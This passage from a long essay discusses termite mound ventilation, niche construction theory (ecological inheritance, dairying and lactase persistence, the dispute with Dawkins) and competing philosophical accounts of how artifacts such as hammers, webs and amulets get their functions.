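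The feedback loop is in a weaker position, because it depended on taller mounds catching more wind. King and colleagues estimate the speed of the circulating air by treating the mound as a loop of pipe:

*V* = *α*Δ*T* *g* *r*² / 16*ν*

Here Δ*T* is the temperature difference between the two sides of the loop, *r* is the radius of the pipe, *g* is gravity, *α* is how much air expands as it warms, and *ν* is the air's kinematic viscosity. The formula doesn't include the mound's height, because a taller loop has more pressure driving the air but also more pipe resisting it, and the two cancel out. So if the sun drives the air, termites can't speed it up just by building higher. With a difference of 3°C and a radius of 3 cm, the formula gives about 35 cm per second, roughly ten times the observed speed, probably because real tunnels have bottlenecks.

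Termites could still improve ventilation by widening the tunnels. According to the formula, doubling the width would quadruple the air speed. A bigger mound also has more wall for gas to diffuse through, and in Namibia the wall seemed to limit gas exchange, since carbon dioxide was almost evenly spread inside. So larger mounds could serve larger colonies, as Turner's comparison suggests. But neither Harvard study tested whether termites widen tunnels or thin walls when the air goes stale.

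The measurements also cast doubt on how closely the colony controls its air. Turner gave the nest's carbon dioxide as about 2 kilopascals above the atmosphere, or roughly 2 per cent. In the later Namibian study it stayed near 5 per cent day and night, which is steady but more than twice the earlier level. In the Indian nest it rose and fell several-fold within 24 hours. A nest that replaced 95 per cent of its air every 20 minutes could not have accumulated carbon dioxide all day, so Turner's rate of exchange can't hold for every species. These termites may tolerate a wide range of conditions. If so, the mound works more like a vent that keeps the air from becoming dangerous than like the body's control of blood gases.

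### The fungus breathes more than the termites

Calling the mound an organ of the colony also raises the question of what the colony includes. By Turner's figures, the fungus accounts for about 85 per cent of the colony's metabolism, and the termites, which do all the building, account for only about 15 per cent. The mound therefore serves mostly as a lung for the fungus, as measured by oxygen used.

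Turner treats the termites, the fungus and the mound as one "superorganism". He regards the mound as the termites' way of coping with the disturbance the fungus causes by breathing so much. The partnership is close. Wisselink and colleagues date it to more than 30 million years ago, and neither partner is known to have gone back to living alone.

The interests of the termites and the fungus differ, however. In most of these termites, the winged young leave the nest without any fungus, so the first workers of a new colony have to collect spores released by mushrooms on established mounds. Termites and fungus therefore reproduce separately, and Wisselink and colleagues describe a resulting conflict over how much to invest in each one's reproduction. Resources that go into mushrooms help the fungus spread but do not produce winged termites. The organs of one body do not usually have this conflict,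 because heart and liver cells depend on the same eggs or sperm to pass on their genes.

The mound could then be a tool the termites use to grow a crop. A farmer may ventilate a cowshed almost entirely for the cows, since they do most of the breathing in it, but the farmer keeps the shed for the milk. On this reading, the fungus benefits from the mound, but the mound doesn't exist for the fungus's sake. However, the fungus needs the shelter as much as the termites need the food, so we can't tell from the gas measurements which of the two is the farmer.

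Dawkins's test could help if variation in the fungus affects the mound. In southern Kenya, *M. michaelseni* builds closed mounds and a close relative, *Macrotermes subhyalinus*, builds mounds with large open shafts. *Termite mound architecture regulates nest temperature* reports that the type of mound correlates with the species of fungus inside. Karibi-Botoye and colleagues report that the closed nests are up to 4°C warmer, so the termites' building may favour some fungi over others. The fungus might also influence how termites build, for example through the gas it produces. The correlation is compatible with both explanations, but the mound would be an extended phenotype of the fungus only if the fungus influences the building.

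### Mounds that outlast their colonies

A mound can also serve colonies that did not build it. Turner calls such a structure a persistor. It lasts because successive generations maintain the same physical object, whereas a gene lasts because organisms copy it. His example is the *heuweltjie*, a low earth mound in South Africa inhabited by *Microhodotermes viator*, a termite that does not grow fungus. Turner put the age of these mounds at about 4,000 years and the life of a colony at three to four years, so a thousand or more colonies could have used the same mound in turn. Niche construction theorists would call this ecological inheritance.

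In 2024 a team led by Michele Francis, a soil scientist at Stellenbosch University, announced much older radiocarbon dates from inhabited heuweltjies along the Buffels River. News reports gave the age as 34,000 years, but that figure comes from carbonate minerals in the mounds. Organic carbon from the same mounds gave ages of 13,000 to 19,000 years, according to Independent on Saturday's *Uncovering ancient wonders* (2024). The two materials therefore don't date the same event, and neither shows that termites lived there continuously.

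Turner's figure for the life of a colony is also doubtful. Wisselink and colleagues point out that in termites like *M. viator* all castes can potentially reproduce, so a colony could in theory replace its king and queen indefinitely. A mound might then have housed one very old colony instead of a thousand short-lived ones. They also note that some researchers dispute whether termites made the heuweltjies.

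A better case is *Macrotermes falciger*, which unquestionably builds its own mounds. Wisselink and colleagues cite one that is at least 2,200 years old. No one has found replacement kings or queens in fungus-growing termites, and a royal pair lives for 20 years at most, so continuous occupation would have taken at least 110 successive colonies. The mound may also have stood empty at times, since plants can protect an abandoned mound from erosion until new termites move in.

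The mound is less like an organ because it can outlast its builders and be taken over by termites that may be unrelated to them, or even of another species, whereas an animal's lungs do not pass to another animal when it dies. In Vogel's comparison, a mound that its builders maintain is somewhat like a snail's shell, but one that later colonies find and occupy is closer to a hermit crab's. The same mound could fit both descriptions at different times.

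### From homeostasis to purpose

Turner believes that physiology also changes the theory of evolution. In 2004 he argued that the extended phenotype leads to a paradox. Biologists usually describe adaptation as an increasingly good fit between phenotype and environment. But if a mound is both part of the termites' phenotype and the environment they live in, the termites seem to be adapting to themselves. Turner proposed to avoid this paradox by explaining adaptation through physiology instead of genes. In his account, organisms achieve a good fit partly by changing their surroundings to suit themselves.

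In later work, Turner went further, presenting homeostasis as an organising principle that cannot be explained in terms of simpler parts and arguing that evolution has an underlying purposefulness that genes lack. By 2025 he was attributing adaptation to the intelligence and self-knowledge of organisms. These claims are about what directs evolution, and his account of how a mound exchanges gas could be correct even if they were all false.

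Turner argues that simple rules for placing soil can't explain the result, because many species build by stigmergy but only a few form colonies as integrated as those of *Macrotermes*. He thinks homeostasis supplies what is missing. But these termites also differ from most others in living with a fungus that uses far more oxygen than they do, as he stresses. Small differences in the rules may matter too. *M. michaelseni* builds tall mounds and its close relative *M. natalensis* builds squat ones, and experiments suggest that this may have to do with how their workers respond to moisture in the air.

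Scarfe's objection in Inference is also relevant here. If homeostasis without self-production is not enough to define life, it is even weaker evidence of intelligence.

Turner himself sets out the standard Darwinian alternative, that homeostasis is one more phenotype. Colonies whose termites had genes that led them to respond to disturbed air by depositing soil would have survived more often, and the response would have spread without any termite knowing what a mound is for. To show that purpose also directs evolution, Turner would need evidence that organisms' goals affect which heritable differences arise or spread, beyond the ordinary effects of survival and reproduction. Measurements of air and soil in living mounds can't provide that evidence.

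## What does niche construction theory say about artifacts?

Turner saw a paradox in termites adapting to surroundings they have partly built. Niche construction theorists consider this normal, because they think most organisms help make the conditions they adapt to. They also think a theory of evolution should describe how organisms and environments change each other.

Richard Lewontin, whose essays started this line of research, expressed the idea in two pairs of equations, which appear in Levins and Lewontin's *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution* (1983). *O* stands for the state of a species and *E* for the state of its environment. The first pair describes the conventional view, which Lewontin rejects:

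d*O*/d*t* = *f*(*O*, *E*) and d*E*/d*t* = *g*(*E*)

How fast the species changes depends on its present traits and on its environment. The environment changes for reasons of its own, such as a shift in the climate. One could therefore calculate the environment's whole history first and then work out how the species responded. In Lewontin's own pair, the environment also depends on the species:

d*O*/d*t* = *f*(*O*, *E*) and d*E*/d*t* = *g*(*O*, *E*)

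Only the second equation is different, but the histories of the organism and its environment now have to be calculated together. Beavers change the pond, the changed pond affects which beavers do best, and their offspring change the pond again. Levins and Lewontin compare this to predators and prey, each of which is part of the other's environment. Biologists already had a theory of how predators and prey evolve together, so the new step was to treat soil, water and air in the same way.

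Lewontin leaves *f* and *g* unspecified, so the equations are a framework and make no predictions on their own. They also cover both changes in the environment itself and changes in how much it matters to the organism. The main example, the sea lion, is of the second kind. Its ancestors were land carnivores for which the water was at first only a marginal habitat. Small changes in their bodies made the water a larger part of their lives, which favoured limbs better suited to swimming, and so on. The sea itself stayed much the same throughout.

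Levins and Lewontin conclude from such examples that organisms construct every aspect of their environment. That goes too far if "construct" means "physically alter". According to *niche construction does it represent a vastly neglected phenomenon in evolutionary thought* (2017), a post on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog Why Evolution Is True, water keeps its hydrodynamic properties when a fish evolves, and snow keeps its colour when a polar bear evolves a white coat. A dam, by contrast, changes where the water is and how fast it flows. The case for artifacts requires only this kind of physical change, so it doesn't depend on Lewontin's broader claim.

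### What one generation leaves to the next

Beaver families often maintain a dam for decades, according to Laland and Sterelny, so a young beaver may grow up beside a pond that its grandparents made. This is ecological inheritance, and Turner's persistors are long-lived examples of it. In Odling-Smee's original description, which Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman (2005) quote in *On the Breadth and Significance of Niche Construction*, organisms can also inherit from "neighbours" who shared their habitat but not their ancestry.

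A dam also passes to the next generation differently from a gene. A young beaver gets copies of its parents' genes, but it gets the dam itself, or whatever remains of it. Laland and colleagues admit that they had given too little thought to how such inheritance works, and that some cases may not meet a strict definition of inheritance.

How much remains depends on how quickly the structure decays and how many animals keep up the work. A toy model shows the effect. Let *R* be the amount of some constructed resource, such as soil that earthworms have worked, as a fraction of the most that the population could maintain. Let *p* be the share of the population that builds. If a fifth of the resource decays each generation, and a population made up entirely of builders adds 0.2, then

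*R*(next) = 0.8*R* + 0.2*p*

When everyone builds, *R* settles at 1. If all building then stops, *R* falls to 0.8 after one generation, 0.64 after two and about 0.33 after five. The fifth generation of non-builders still has a third of the resource because its ancestors built. In Lewontin's terms, *p* belongs to *O* and *R* to *E*, and the 0.2*p* term makes the environment depend on the organism. If rain supplied the resource instead, the environment would change independently of the organism, as in his first pair of equations.

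Suppose instead that building declines gradually. *R* has reached 0.4, and the share of the population that builds starts at 90 per cent and falls by ten percentage points each generation. The resource still grows for four generations, to 0.50, 0.56, 0.588 and 0.590, because the remaining builders add more than decay removes. Suppose also that a second gene, unrelated to building, has a variant that helps its carriers whenever *R* is above 0.5. This variant would begin to spread only after building had started to decline, and would keep spreading until only 30 per cent of the population was building.

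Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman studied arrangements like this in population-genetic models from 1996 onwards. One gene affects how organisms change a resource, and the resource affects which variants of another gene do well. Laland and Sterelny report that when selection on the first gene stopped or reversed, the resource kept accumulating for several generations and the second gene kept changing in its original direction. They call this evolutionary momentum. The models also produced inertia, in which a population left a stable equilibrium more slowly, or only under unusually strong selection. In some cases construction outweighed other sources of selection, so that otherwise harmful variants spread to the whole population.

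These were specialised models with two genes and an infinite population. They had no spatial structure, so any addition to the resource benefited everyone equally. A variant for higher dams could not spread under that condition, as in the earlier beaver example. But the dams could still change selection on other genes. In *Niche construction*, Odling-Smee found this effect missing from earlier analyses.

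The other gene may even be in another species. Bacteria called *Buchnera* live inside aphids, which cause their host plants to put more of the amino acid cysteine into the sap. The bacteria's own gene for making cysteine has stopped working, and Laland and Sterelny suggest that the bacteria no longer needed it.

Construction can also prevent evolutionary change. Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman describe three closely related species of tree frog that keep their eggs moist in different ways. One lays them in water, one urinates on them, and one builds a nest of mucus bubbles. Only the nest is an artifact, but all three habits reduce the pressure to evolve a water-resistant egg. An artifact may therefore affect its makers by keeping them from evolving a trait. Earthworms may be another example of construction preventing change, since they still have the physiology of freshwater worms.

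### The dispute with Dawkins

Dawkins groups an artifact with the genes that lead animals to make it. Niche construction theorists place it in the environment, where it can affect selection on its makers and their descendants. In a review of the theorists' book, Sterelny raised the possibility that Dawkins's description is enough. If nests evolve just as other complex adaptations do, then building a nest is another adaptation to the environment. Laland and colleagues replied in 2005 that nests do not evolve in just the same way, because their effects carry over from one generation to the next and produce the momentum and inertia found in niche construction models.

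The two groupings are compatible because how the dam is classified depends on the gene in question. The dam is an effect of a gene that leads beavers to build higher, but it also helps determine whether a gene that affects disease resistance spreads. Parts of the body can play both roles too. A heavier skull would change selection on the neck muscles, but nobody concludes that the skull is outside the animal. So counting the dam as part of the environment in this sense doesn't show that it is separate from the beaver.

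Dawkins and the niche construction theorists disagree more seriously about by-products. *Why is niche construction contentious?*, a page on the theorists' website, defines an evolutionary niche as the sum of all the selection pressures on a population. Niche construction therefore includes plant litter and migration as well as birds' nests and digging. Dawkins, who excludes by-products from the extended phenotype, objected that the term was too broad. In his 2004 reply, quoted in On Memetics' *The problem with niche construction* (2011), he proposed calling by-products "niche changing" and keeping "construction" for changes that benefit the organism making them.

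Laland and his co-authors answer with the example of snails in the Negev desert, which eat lichens that grow beneath the surface of limestone. The snails have to eat the rock to reach the lichens, and they excrete it as soil. They break down about a tonne of rock per hectare each year, enough to affect which plants and animals live where. Making soil is a by-product of eating lichen, which is an adaptation, but the soil has far larger consequences. Similarly, earthworms change selection on later worms both by lining their burrows with leaves, which is probably an adaptation, and by altering the chemistry of the soil, which probably isn't.

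This is convincing as an argument about evolution, because selection depends on what conditions are like, not on why they arose. But Laland and his co-authors accept that natural selection can refine a constructing adaptation in a way that it can't refine a by-product, which is why a weaverbird's nest has an intricate structure and detritus doesn't. The snails' soil is also not an artifact, because the snails don't make it for any use. By-products are therefore important to the study of evolution, but very few of them are artifacts.

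The dispute about learned behaviour matters more for human technology. An extended phenotype requires variation in the builders' genes. Laland, Matthews and Feldman (2016), in *An introduction to niche construction theory*, point out that niche construction does not, so farming can qualify even if people learn it entirely from one another. They report that growing and eating starchy foods favoured people with extra copies of the gene for salivary amylase, an enzyme that digests starch. This explanation does not depend on finding a gene for growing crops.

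### Milk and genes

The best-researched human example is dairy farming. Babies digest lactose, the sugar in milk, with the enzyme lactase. Many people produce much less lactase after childhood, but some keep producing it as adults, a trait called lactase persistence. Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues (2014) report in *The Niche Construction Perspective* that the gene variants responsible are more common in populations with a history of dairy farming.

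This correlation could have arisen because people who could already digest milk were more likely to take up dairying, or because dairying gave an advantage to those who could digest it. Research has established that dairying came first, much of it by people sympathetic to niche construction or to the related study of how genes and culture evolve together. Many biologists had long believed that the variants spread first. Influence may then have gone both ways once dairying began, with groups relying more on milk as more of their adults became able to drink it.

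Laland argues in the same article that no genes cause dairying, so it would fail Dawkins's test. Yet people changed which of their own genes spread when they took up dairying. The evidence is about the whole practice, which includes cattle and learned skills as well as pens and vessels, so it doesn't show how much any single artifact contributed. The correlation and the order of events also don't explain why adults who could digest milk left more descendants.

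### Is niche construction a cause of evolution?

Laland and four sceptics wrote the 2014 article together, agreeing about what happened with dairying but not about how to describe it. The sceptics define evolution as change in the frequency of DNA sequences in a population, and say that four processes produce it: natural selection, chance fluctuations (genetic drift), mutation and migration. On their account, dairying changed what people ate, and natural selection then changed the frequency of the gene variants. A change in climate could also alter selection, but nobody calls climate an evolutionary process. They therefore think that counting niche construction as an evolutionary process alongside natural selection confuses a process with one of its causes.

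Laland replied that dairying differs from a change in the weather, which happens independently of the population. What organisms build depends on how many of them build and on what they have inherited or learned. Their activities tend to push the environment in particular directions, often for many generations, and he thinks anything that biases selection so systematically should count as an evolutionary process.

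Scott-Phillips and colleagues also disagreed among themselves about whether niche construction helps to explain why organisms suit their surroundings. Laland argued that it usually benefits the builder in the short term, since selection or learning would eliminate activities that were harmful on average. The sceptics answered that organisms often make conditions worse. Parasites competing inside a host, for example, may use up its resources so fast that they kill it sooner. The sceptics saw no process that sorts good construction from bad in the way that natural selection systematically retains what improves fitness.

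For most animals the sceptics have the stronger argument, because Laland relies partly on sorting through selection. Human technology is different because people can notice that a roof leaks and repair it without any change in their genes. Advocates of niche construction say that human housing improves the fit between people and their surroundings without being an adaptation in the strict sense. Here the sorting happens through learning and deliberate choice, so the theory adds more to the standard account.

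The sceptics also asked for a prediction that standard theory could not explain even in principle, and Laland did not offer one. All five agreed that biologists can study the effects of beaver dams with standard methods. Laland claimed that biologists who think in terms of niche construction are more likely to study them. The sceptics accepted that this might be true of the dams, but pointed out that biologists since Darwin had studied how organisms alter the selection they face.

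In 2016 Laland and colleagues set out a more demanding test for evolution by niche construction. Researchers must show that an organism significantly changed its environment, that the change affected selection on some population, and that this population evolved as a result. Laland and colleagues acknowledged that for many nests and burrows, nobody had yet shown such an evolutionary effect on the builders or any other species. They cited better evidence from other organisms, including experiments with evolving microbes, yeast that alters fruit to attract the flies that spread it, and hermit crabs that modify their shells. In another experiment, adult fish altered their ecosystem in ways that affected which young fish in the next generation did best.

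Much of the disagreement is over what counts as an evolutionary process, and further examples like dairying can't settle that. The 2017 post on Coyne's blog calls the wider movement to revise evolutionary theory largely misguided, but treats as uncontroversial the idea that organisms change the selection they face. A more promising question is whether organisms tend to alter their environments in ways that suit them. According to the 2014 paper, research could potentially answer this, though its authors disagreed about how easily.

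### Why feedback is not enough for a function

Dawkins explains why beavers build dams, and Turner describes the physiological function a mound serves for the colony living in it. Niche construction theory adds an explanation of how living with such a structure affects later generations, including those that did not build it. The 2016 test does not require genes for building, so a computer or an AI system could meet it by changing which heritable traits help people survive and reproduce.

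Niche construction theory does not establish what an artifact is for. A beaver's pond provides shelter and may also expose the beavers to disease. Both effects can change selection on beavers, so both count as niche construction. Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman state that the distinction between adaptations and mere effects is irrelevant to this kind of feedback. But a theory of function needs that distinction to explain why a dam has failed if it holds back no water, but not if it spreads no disease.

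A dairy herd would also have served its purpose just as well if it had never affected anyone's genes, because farmers kept animals for milk before the variants for lactase persistence became common. Being inherited doesn't give an artifact a function either, since one generation can leave the next a polluted pond. To say what a beaver dam is for, we need to know which of its effects explain why beavers build or maintain it.

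## How can an artifact get a real function from its maker?

If a beaver dam is for holding back water, then holding back water must be part of why the dam exists. This is puzzling, because the dam has to exist before it can hold anything back. A theory of function has to explain how an effect can help account for the thing that produces it. It also has to explain why a dam that lets water through is malfunctioning, while a fallen tree that does the same is not.

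Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, call these the teleological and normative dimensions of function. Ruth Millikan, who developed a leading version of the selected-effect account, points out in *Biofunctions* that a norm can be any measure from which things can depart. "Normative" doesn't mean morally good here, so a thumbscrew that hurts its victim is working properly.

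Some philosophers define function without reference to purpose. In 1975 Robert Cummins defined a thing's function as what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system. But as Millikan explains, someone first has to choose the capacity. A washing machine's motor helps it clean clothes, but also helps it rattle the dishes in the cupboard and warm the room. By this definition, clouds have the function of producing rain in the water cycle, although they have no purpose and can't malfunction. Cummins's definition is useful for explaining how a machine works, but a function that depends on what an investigator wants to explain is not real in the sense that matters here.

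### A loop through the living system

Mossio and colleagues look for the missing explanation in how living things keep themselves going. A candle flame is a simple example. Its heat vaporises the wax, keeps the temperature high enough for burning, and sets up air currents that bring in oxygen. The flame is there partly because of what it does, since its heat at one moment helps to produce the flame at the next. But nobody assigns functions to the parts of a flame. Mossio and colleagues think this is because all its ingredients together make a single contribution to keeping it alight, whereas an organism builds many parts that help to maintain it in different ways.

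On their organizational account, a part has a function if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **Contribution:** the part helps to maintain the organization of the system.
- **Upkeep:** the organization of the system produces and maintains the part.
- **Differentiation:** the system produces different structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

A part of a self-maintaining system helps to maintain the system, which in turn produces and maintains the part. This loop explains why the part is there. It also sets a standard for what the part should do, because the system stops existing if its parts don't do enough to maintain it. A part malfunctions when the system still produces and maintains it but it no longer makes its contribution. Oxygen and gravity also help to maintain an animal, but the animal doesn't produce them, so Mossio and colleagues call them useful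 rather than functional.

According to claim 2, anything that serves a living system has a real function. The case of oxygen shows that this is too strong. On the organizational account, the system must also produce and maintain the thing that serves it.

### A heart, a web and a hammer

Mossio and colleagues leave artifacts for later work, but we can apply their conditions to a spider's web and a hammer as well as to a heart. A heart meets the contribution condition by pumping blood, which carries nutrients and waste and helps keep the body's temperature and acidity stable. A web meets it by catching insects for the spider to eat.

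A hammer helps to maintain a person only when someone uses it, for example to mend a roof, so it meets the contribution condition only through its users. The contribution needn't be necessary for survival. Eyes have a function because a sighted person's way of living depends on them, even though people can survive without sight. In the same way, a carpenter's hammer could qualify even though the carpenter could live without it.

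The body maintains the heart, which it grows and supplies with blood. A spider makes silk, spins the web and repairs or replaces it. In a footnote, Mossio and colleagues suggest that artifacts may differ from biological traits in not depending on their makers for maintenance. By that test, a web that needs constant repair belongs with biological traits, as does a termite mound whose builders keep replacing eroded soil. A steel hammer belongs with artifacts, because it can lie in a drawer for decades without upkeep. Mossio and colleagues also describe functional parts as arising within the system. Whether a web arises within the system depends on where the spider's organization ends, and therefore on the formal definition of closure.

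The hammer raises a further problem because its maker and its user are usually different people. A carpenter who buys a hammer didn't produce it, so for the carpenter alone it is merely useful, like oxygen. The toolmaker produced it, but it helps to maintain someone else. The system must include both people to meet both conditions. Suppose a smith makes a hammer for a carpenter, who mends the smith's roof in return. The hammer now helps to maintain the pair whose work produced it, and the smith makes hammers because they drive nails. A modern economy could work as a much larger loop of the same kind. But then the hammer's function comes from an arrangement between makers and users, rather than from the maker alone, as claim 4 suggests.

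The differentiation condition applies to the whole system rather than to each part. Spiders and people both have many organs that do different work. A hammer's head and handle also do different work, but this doesn't matter because the hammer doesn't produce them. *Functional Relations Between Biological Systems* (Holt 2020) draws the same contrast between organisms and machines, which both have functional parts although only organisms maintain themselves.

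It is less clear whether the smith and the carpenter form a self-maintaining system. Mossio and colleagues suggest that organisms can belong to "second-order" systems, such as a series of generations, but acknowledge that nobody has worked out a theory of them. They need one to explain reproductive organs, which don't maintain the individual that has them. They also need one to explain many animal artifacts. A wasp's mud vessel serves the wasp's young rather than the wasp, and many birds build nests mainly for their eggs and chicks. So the three conditions fit a spider's web better than they fit some of the most familiar animal artifacts.

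### Functions from the past

On the selected-effect account, a thing's function depends on its history. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) describes two ways a thing can acquire a function. It may be a copy of earlier things and exist because they had a certain effect, which is how hearts have the function of pumping blood. Or it may be made by something that has its own function and normally performs that function by making such things. Millikan calls this second kind of function a derived proper function.

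A spider's web seems to have a derived function, meaning one that passes from a producer to its product. Spiders don't copy old webs, but their web-building behaviour has the function of catching prey and performs it by producing a web. Having a derived function is different from having a function only because of serving a separate system. For example, the pattern an octopus takes on to match a particular rock would have a derived function in Millikan's sense, although it is part of the animal's own body.

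A hammer can get the function of driving nails from both copying and intention. People copied earlier hammers because those hammers drove nails well, and the toolmaker intends this one to drive nails. Millikan argues that an intention has a function that matches its content, and that it can pass this function on to what the person makes. Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, objects that artifacts then have two functions with the same content, so that an umbrella, for example, has the function of keeping off rain twice over. This duplication is untidy but does little harm, and keeping the two sources separate helps because they sometimes give an artifact different functions.

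Artiga also reports that some philosophers think the notion of a derived function is confused. In *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, Roloff replies that every selected-effect theory needs the notion. Without derived functions, such a theory would struggle to explain the function of anything too new to have ancestors.

Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, explains function by selection alone and uses domesticated animals to connect the functions of organs with those of tools. Breeders gave the Basset Hound long ears because, on her account, the ears trap scent when the dog is tracking game. Few Americans now hunt with Bassets, but breeders still select for long ears because people find them cute, so the ears' function has changed even though their shape hasn't. Eaton argues that tools develop in much the same way. They vary, people keep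 and copy the ones that suit them best, and small improvements accumulate. A hammer is for driving nails because people selected and copied earlier hammers for doing so. She acknowledges that artifacts don't reproduce themselves or have genes, but thinks the comparison still holds.

Eaton offers her theory as an alternative to one based on makers' intentions. She argues that it would take something like magic to put a maker's goals inside a lifeless object. But a function doesn't have to be inside the object. Eaton herself imagines a Martian archaeologist who finds two physically almost identical objects and can't tell from physical analysis alone what they are for. The history of selection that her theory relies on isn't inside the object either. People also have a purpose in mind when they select a hammer because it drives nails well, so her account reduces the role of the original maker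 but still involves intentions.

Christensen and Bickhard, in *Function as Design versus Function as Usefulness*, raise the more general difficulty that functions based on history make no causal difference now. Millikan accepts that if a perfect double of a person came together by accident, its heart would have no function, however well it pumped. This seems wrong for a heart that is keeping someone alive, and the organizational account has the advantage that it bases function on what the heart does now. The same result is easier to accept for tools. A hammer-shaped lump of iron that formed by accident isn't for driving nails until somebody decides to use it that way.

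### Functions from intentions

The simplest intention-based theory is that a hammer is for driving nails because its designer, producer or user means it to be. This explains why the hammer exists and what would count as its failing. But some artifacts seem to have functions that nobody intended. Artiga gives the example of a totem pole that strengthens a group's sense of identity, though nobody planned or noticed this. Intentions are also too easy to form to be enough on their own. Someone sitting at home can't turn the Eiffel Tower into a giant bird's nest by deciding that this is its function.

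Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas tie functions to use plans, so that an object doesn't get a function just because someone wants it to have one. A use plan is a series of actions with an object that should achieve some goal, and designers typically work out such plans and pass them on to users. Houkes and Vermaas also require a "measure of support", which is a good reason to expect the object to have the effect. A hammer is for driving nails because it has a place in a plan for driving them and people have good reason to think the plan works. A tea bag can't have the function of taking someone to the moon, even if its owner hopes that it will. Artiga regards this as mainly a theory of when people are justified in ascribing a function to a thing, rather than of when the thing has one.

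Artiga's own dual-aspect theory combines intention with history. An artifact has a paradigm function when it meets two conditions. People have reproduced artifacts of its type partly because they had a certain effect, and someone with control over the artifact designs it, produces it or intends to use it for that effect. The requirement of control rules out the Eiffel Tower example. Hammers meet both conditions, so driving nails is a paradigm function. Artiga counts a function as marginal when only one condition is met. For example, people have reproduced totem poles partly because of their effect on group identity, though nobody intends that effect, and an amulet is meant to ward off the evil eye but has no history of doing so. A rock that happens to block the wind meets neither condition, so blocking the wind isn't its function.

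Artiga insists that this is one concept with two dimensions, just as "bird" is one concept even though some birds are more typical than others. But either condition is probably enough for a function, so the theory comes close to saying that artifacts can get functions in two ways. Its main advantage is that it explains why hammers are clear examples of artifacts with functions and amulets are not.

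### Does depending on a user make a function less real?

A derived function depends on somebody's needs or ends, but it isn't a matter of opinion. A kettle with a broken element has failed even if its owner hasn't noticed. Functions within biology can also depend on another system. Holt argues that in symbiosis many parts and activities serve ends outside the organism that has them. She thinks symbiosis differs fundamentally from the case of artifacts, but it shows that a function can serve another system's ends and still be a biological fact.

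However, derived functions can be less durable. Eaton imagines an archaeologist who arrives after an explosion has killed all life on Earth. On the selected-effect account, a surviving fork is still for eating, because its history hasn't changed. On the organizational account, it no longer has a function, because no living users remain for it to help. This loss doesn't show that the fork's function was never real, since a heart also loses its function on this account when the body dies.

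Four other cases separate the theories more clearly. The table applies each theory to them.

| Case | Organizational | Selected-effect (Millikan) | Intention-based | Dual-aspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first zipper, before anyone wears it | None yet | Fastening, derived from the inventor's intention | Fastening | Fastening (marginal) |
| A can opener with a factory defect | Opening cans | Opening cans | Opening cans | Opening cans |
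| A phonograph that people buy for music | Playing music, if this helps to maintain its users | Playing music, once makers copy it for that | Dictation or music, depending on whose intention counts | Playing music |
| An amulet against the evil eye | Not protection | Arguably protection, derived from the maker's intention | Protection | Protection (marginal) |

The first zipper is awkward for the organizational account. If an early version jammed, its inventor, Otto Gideon Sundback, would naturally say that it was for fastening clothes but didn't work yet. Mossio and colleagues define malfunction by reference to an established way of living in which that type of part has a function, and none existed yet for zippers. On their account we can say that Sundback's plan failed, but not that his zipper malfunctioned. An intention-based theory can say that it malfunctioned, and so can Millikan's,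 because she allows intentions to pass functions on to new things.

Under all four theories, a defective can opener can count as a can opener that fails. For the organizational account, this works only if the contribution condition applies to can openers as a type, since this one has never helped anybody. The same is true of a fire extinguisher nobody ever has to use. The problem for Houkes and Vermaas is different, because nobody has reason to expect a badly broken tool to work. They suggest that it keeps its function if someone can repair it. Artiga objects that a ruined phone would then gain or lose its function as repair technology changed.

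The theories also differ on how serious a failure is. Christensen and Bickhard object that, on the selected-effect account, mild shortsightedness is just as dysfunctional as total heart failure, because in both cases a part isn't doing what it was selected to do. If we judge failure by its effect on a living system, we can explain why a fire extinguisher's failure matters more than a can opener's.

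Repurposed objects show that a maker's intention doesn't permanently settle what an artifact is for. According to Eaton, Thomas Edison saw the phonograph of 1877 as a machine for dictation, for making talking books for the blind and for preserving the last words of the dying. Playing music was almost an afterthought, but it soon became the phonograph's function. A change of use by one person has less effect. Eaton describes a fork that its owner uses only to scrape burnt food off pans, and holds that it is still for eating. Under Artiga's theory, the fork would also have a marginal scraping function.

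On the organizational account, scraping pans could be the fork's function if the owner keeps it only for that, because scraping then explains why the fork is still in the kitchen, though not why anyone made it. By similar reasoning, Mossio and colleagues allow that a heart's sound might have a secondary function where it helps doctors keep people, and therefore hearts, alive. *Artifacts and intervention* develops a related idea for whole kinds of artifact, by including in their functions the conditions under which the kind persists now.

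Intention-based and organism-based theories disagree most sharply about amulets. On an intention-based theory, an amulet's function is to protect its wearer from the evil eye, and it always fails. On the organism-based view, this can't be its function, because no amulet has ever helped to maintain anyone by keeping off the evil eye. If amulets calm their wearers and people keep making them for that reason, then on this view calming is their function.

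Artiga defends the intention-based verdict with the example of homeopathic remedies. He argues that when scientists object that these remedies don't cure diseases, they are assuming that curing diseases is what the remedies are for. But the scientists could be rejecting the sellers' claim that the remedies cure diseases, which is false whether or not the remedies have a function. So the argument isn't conclusive, although it reflects how people usually talk about things that never work.

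Cigarettes create the opposite problem. They do what makers and smokers want, so an intention-based theory gives them the function of delivering nicotine. But they damage the smoker's body, so they fail the contribution condition for the smoker. One could enlarge the system to include the tobacco companies, which cigarettes help to maintain, but the account might then be too broad, because almost anything that sells would have a function.

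### Is the living maker doing any work?

To find out what a zipper or a cigarette is for, we usually ask what people want from it. That these people also breathe and digest food seems irrelevant. If a spirit without a body could design a hammer, the hammer would still be for driving nails. A spider's need for food explains the function of its web, but intentions alone appear to explain the functions of human artifacts.

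Defenders of the organism-based view can reply that intentions are activities of a living system. Millikan's theory is one way to develop this reply. Natural selection favoured creatures that could form plans and carry them out. An intention has the function of bringing about whatever the person intends, and the hammer's function derives from the intention's function. The hammer's function therefore depends on a living thing, and on the history that gave living things like us the ability to make plans.

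*Purposes, Parts, and Persons* (2020) accepts that intentions, and the brain mechanisms behind them, plausibly have biological functions, but it doesn't follow that intentions have a purpose only because of those functions. The paper distinguishes proximate purposes, which belong to a person's intentions, from ultimate purposes, which belong to the brain mechanisms, and argues that proximate purposes don't reduce to ultimate ones. For example, selection favoured our capacity to plan because it helped our ancestors to leave descendants, but people use that capacity to make contraceptives. To know what a contraceptive is for, we have to know what its makers and users intend, which we can't work out from the evolutionary history of planning.

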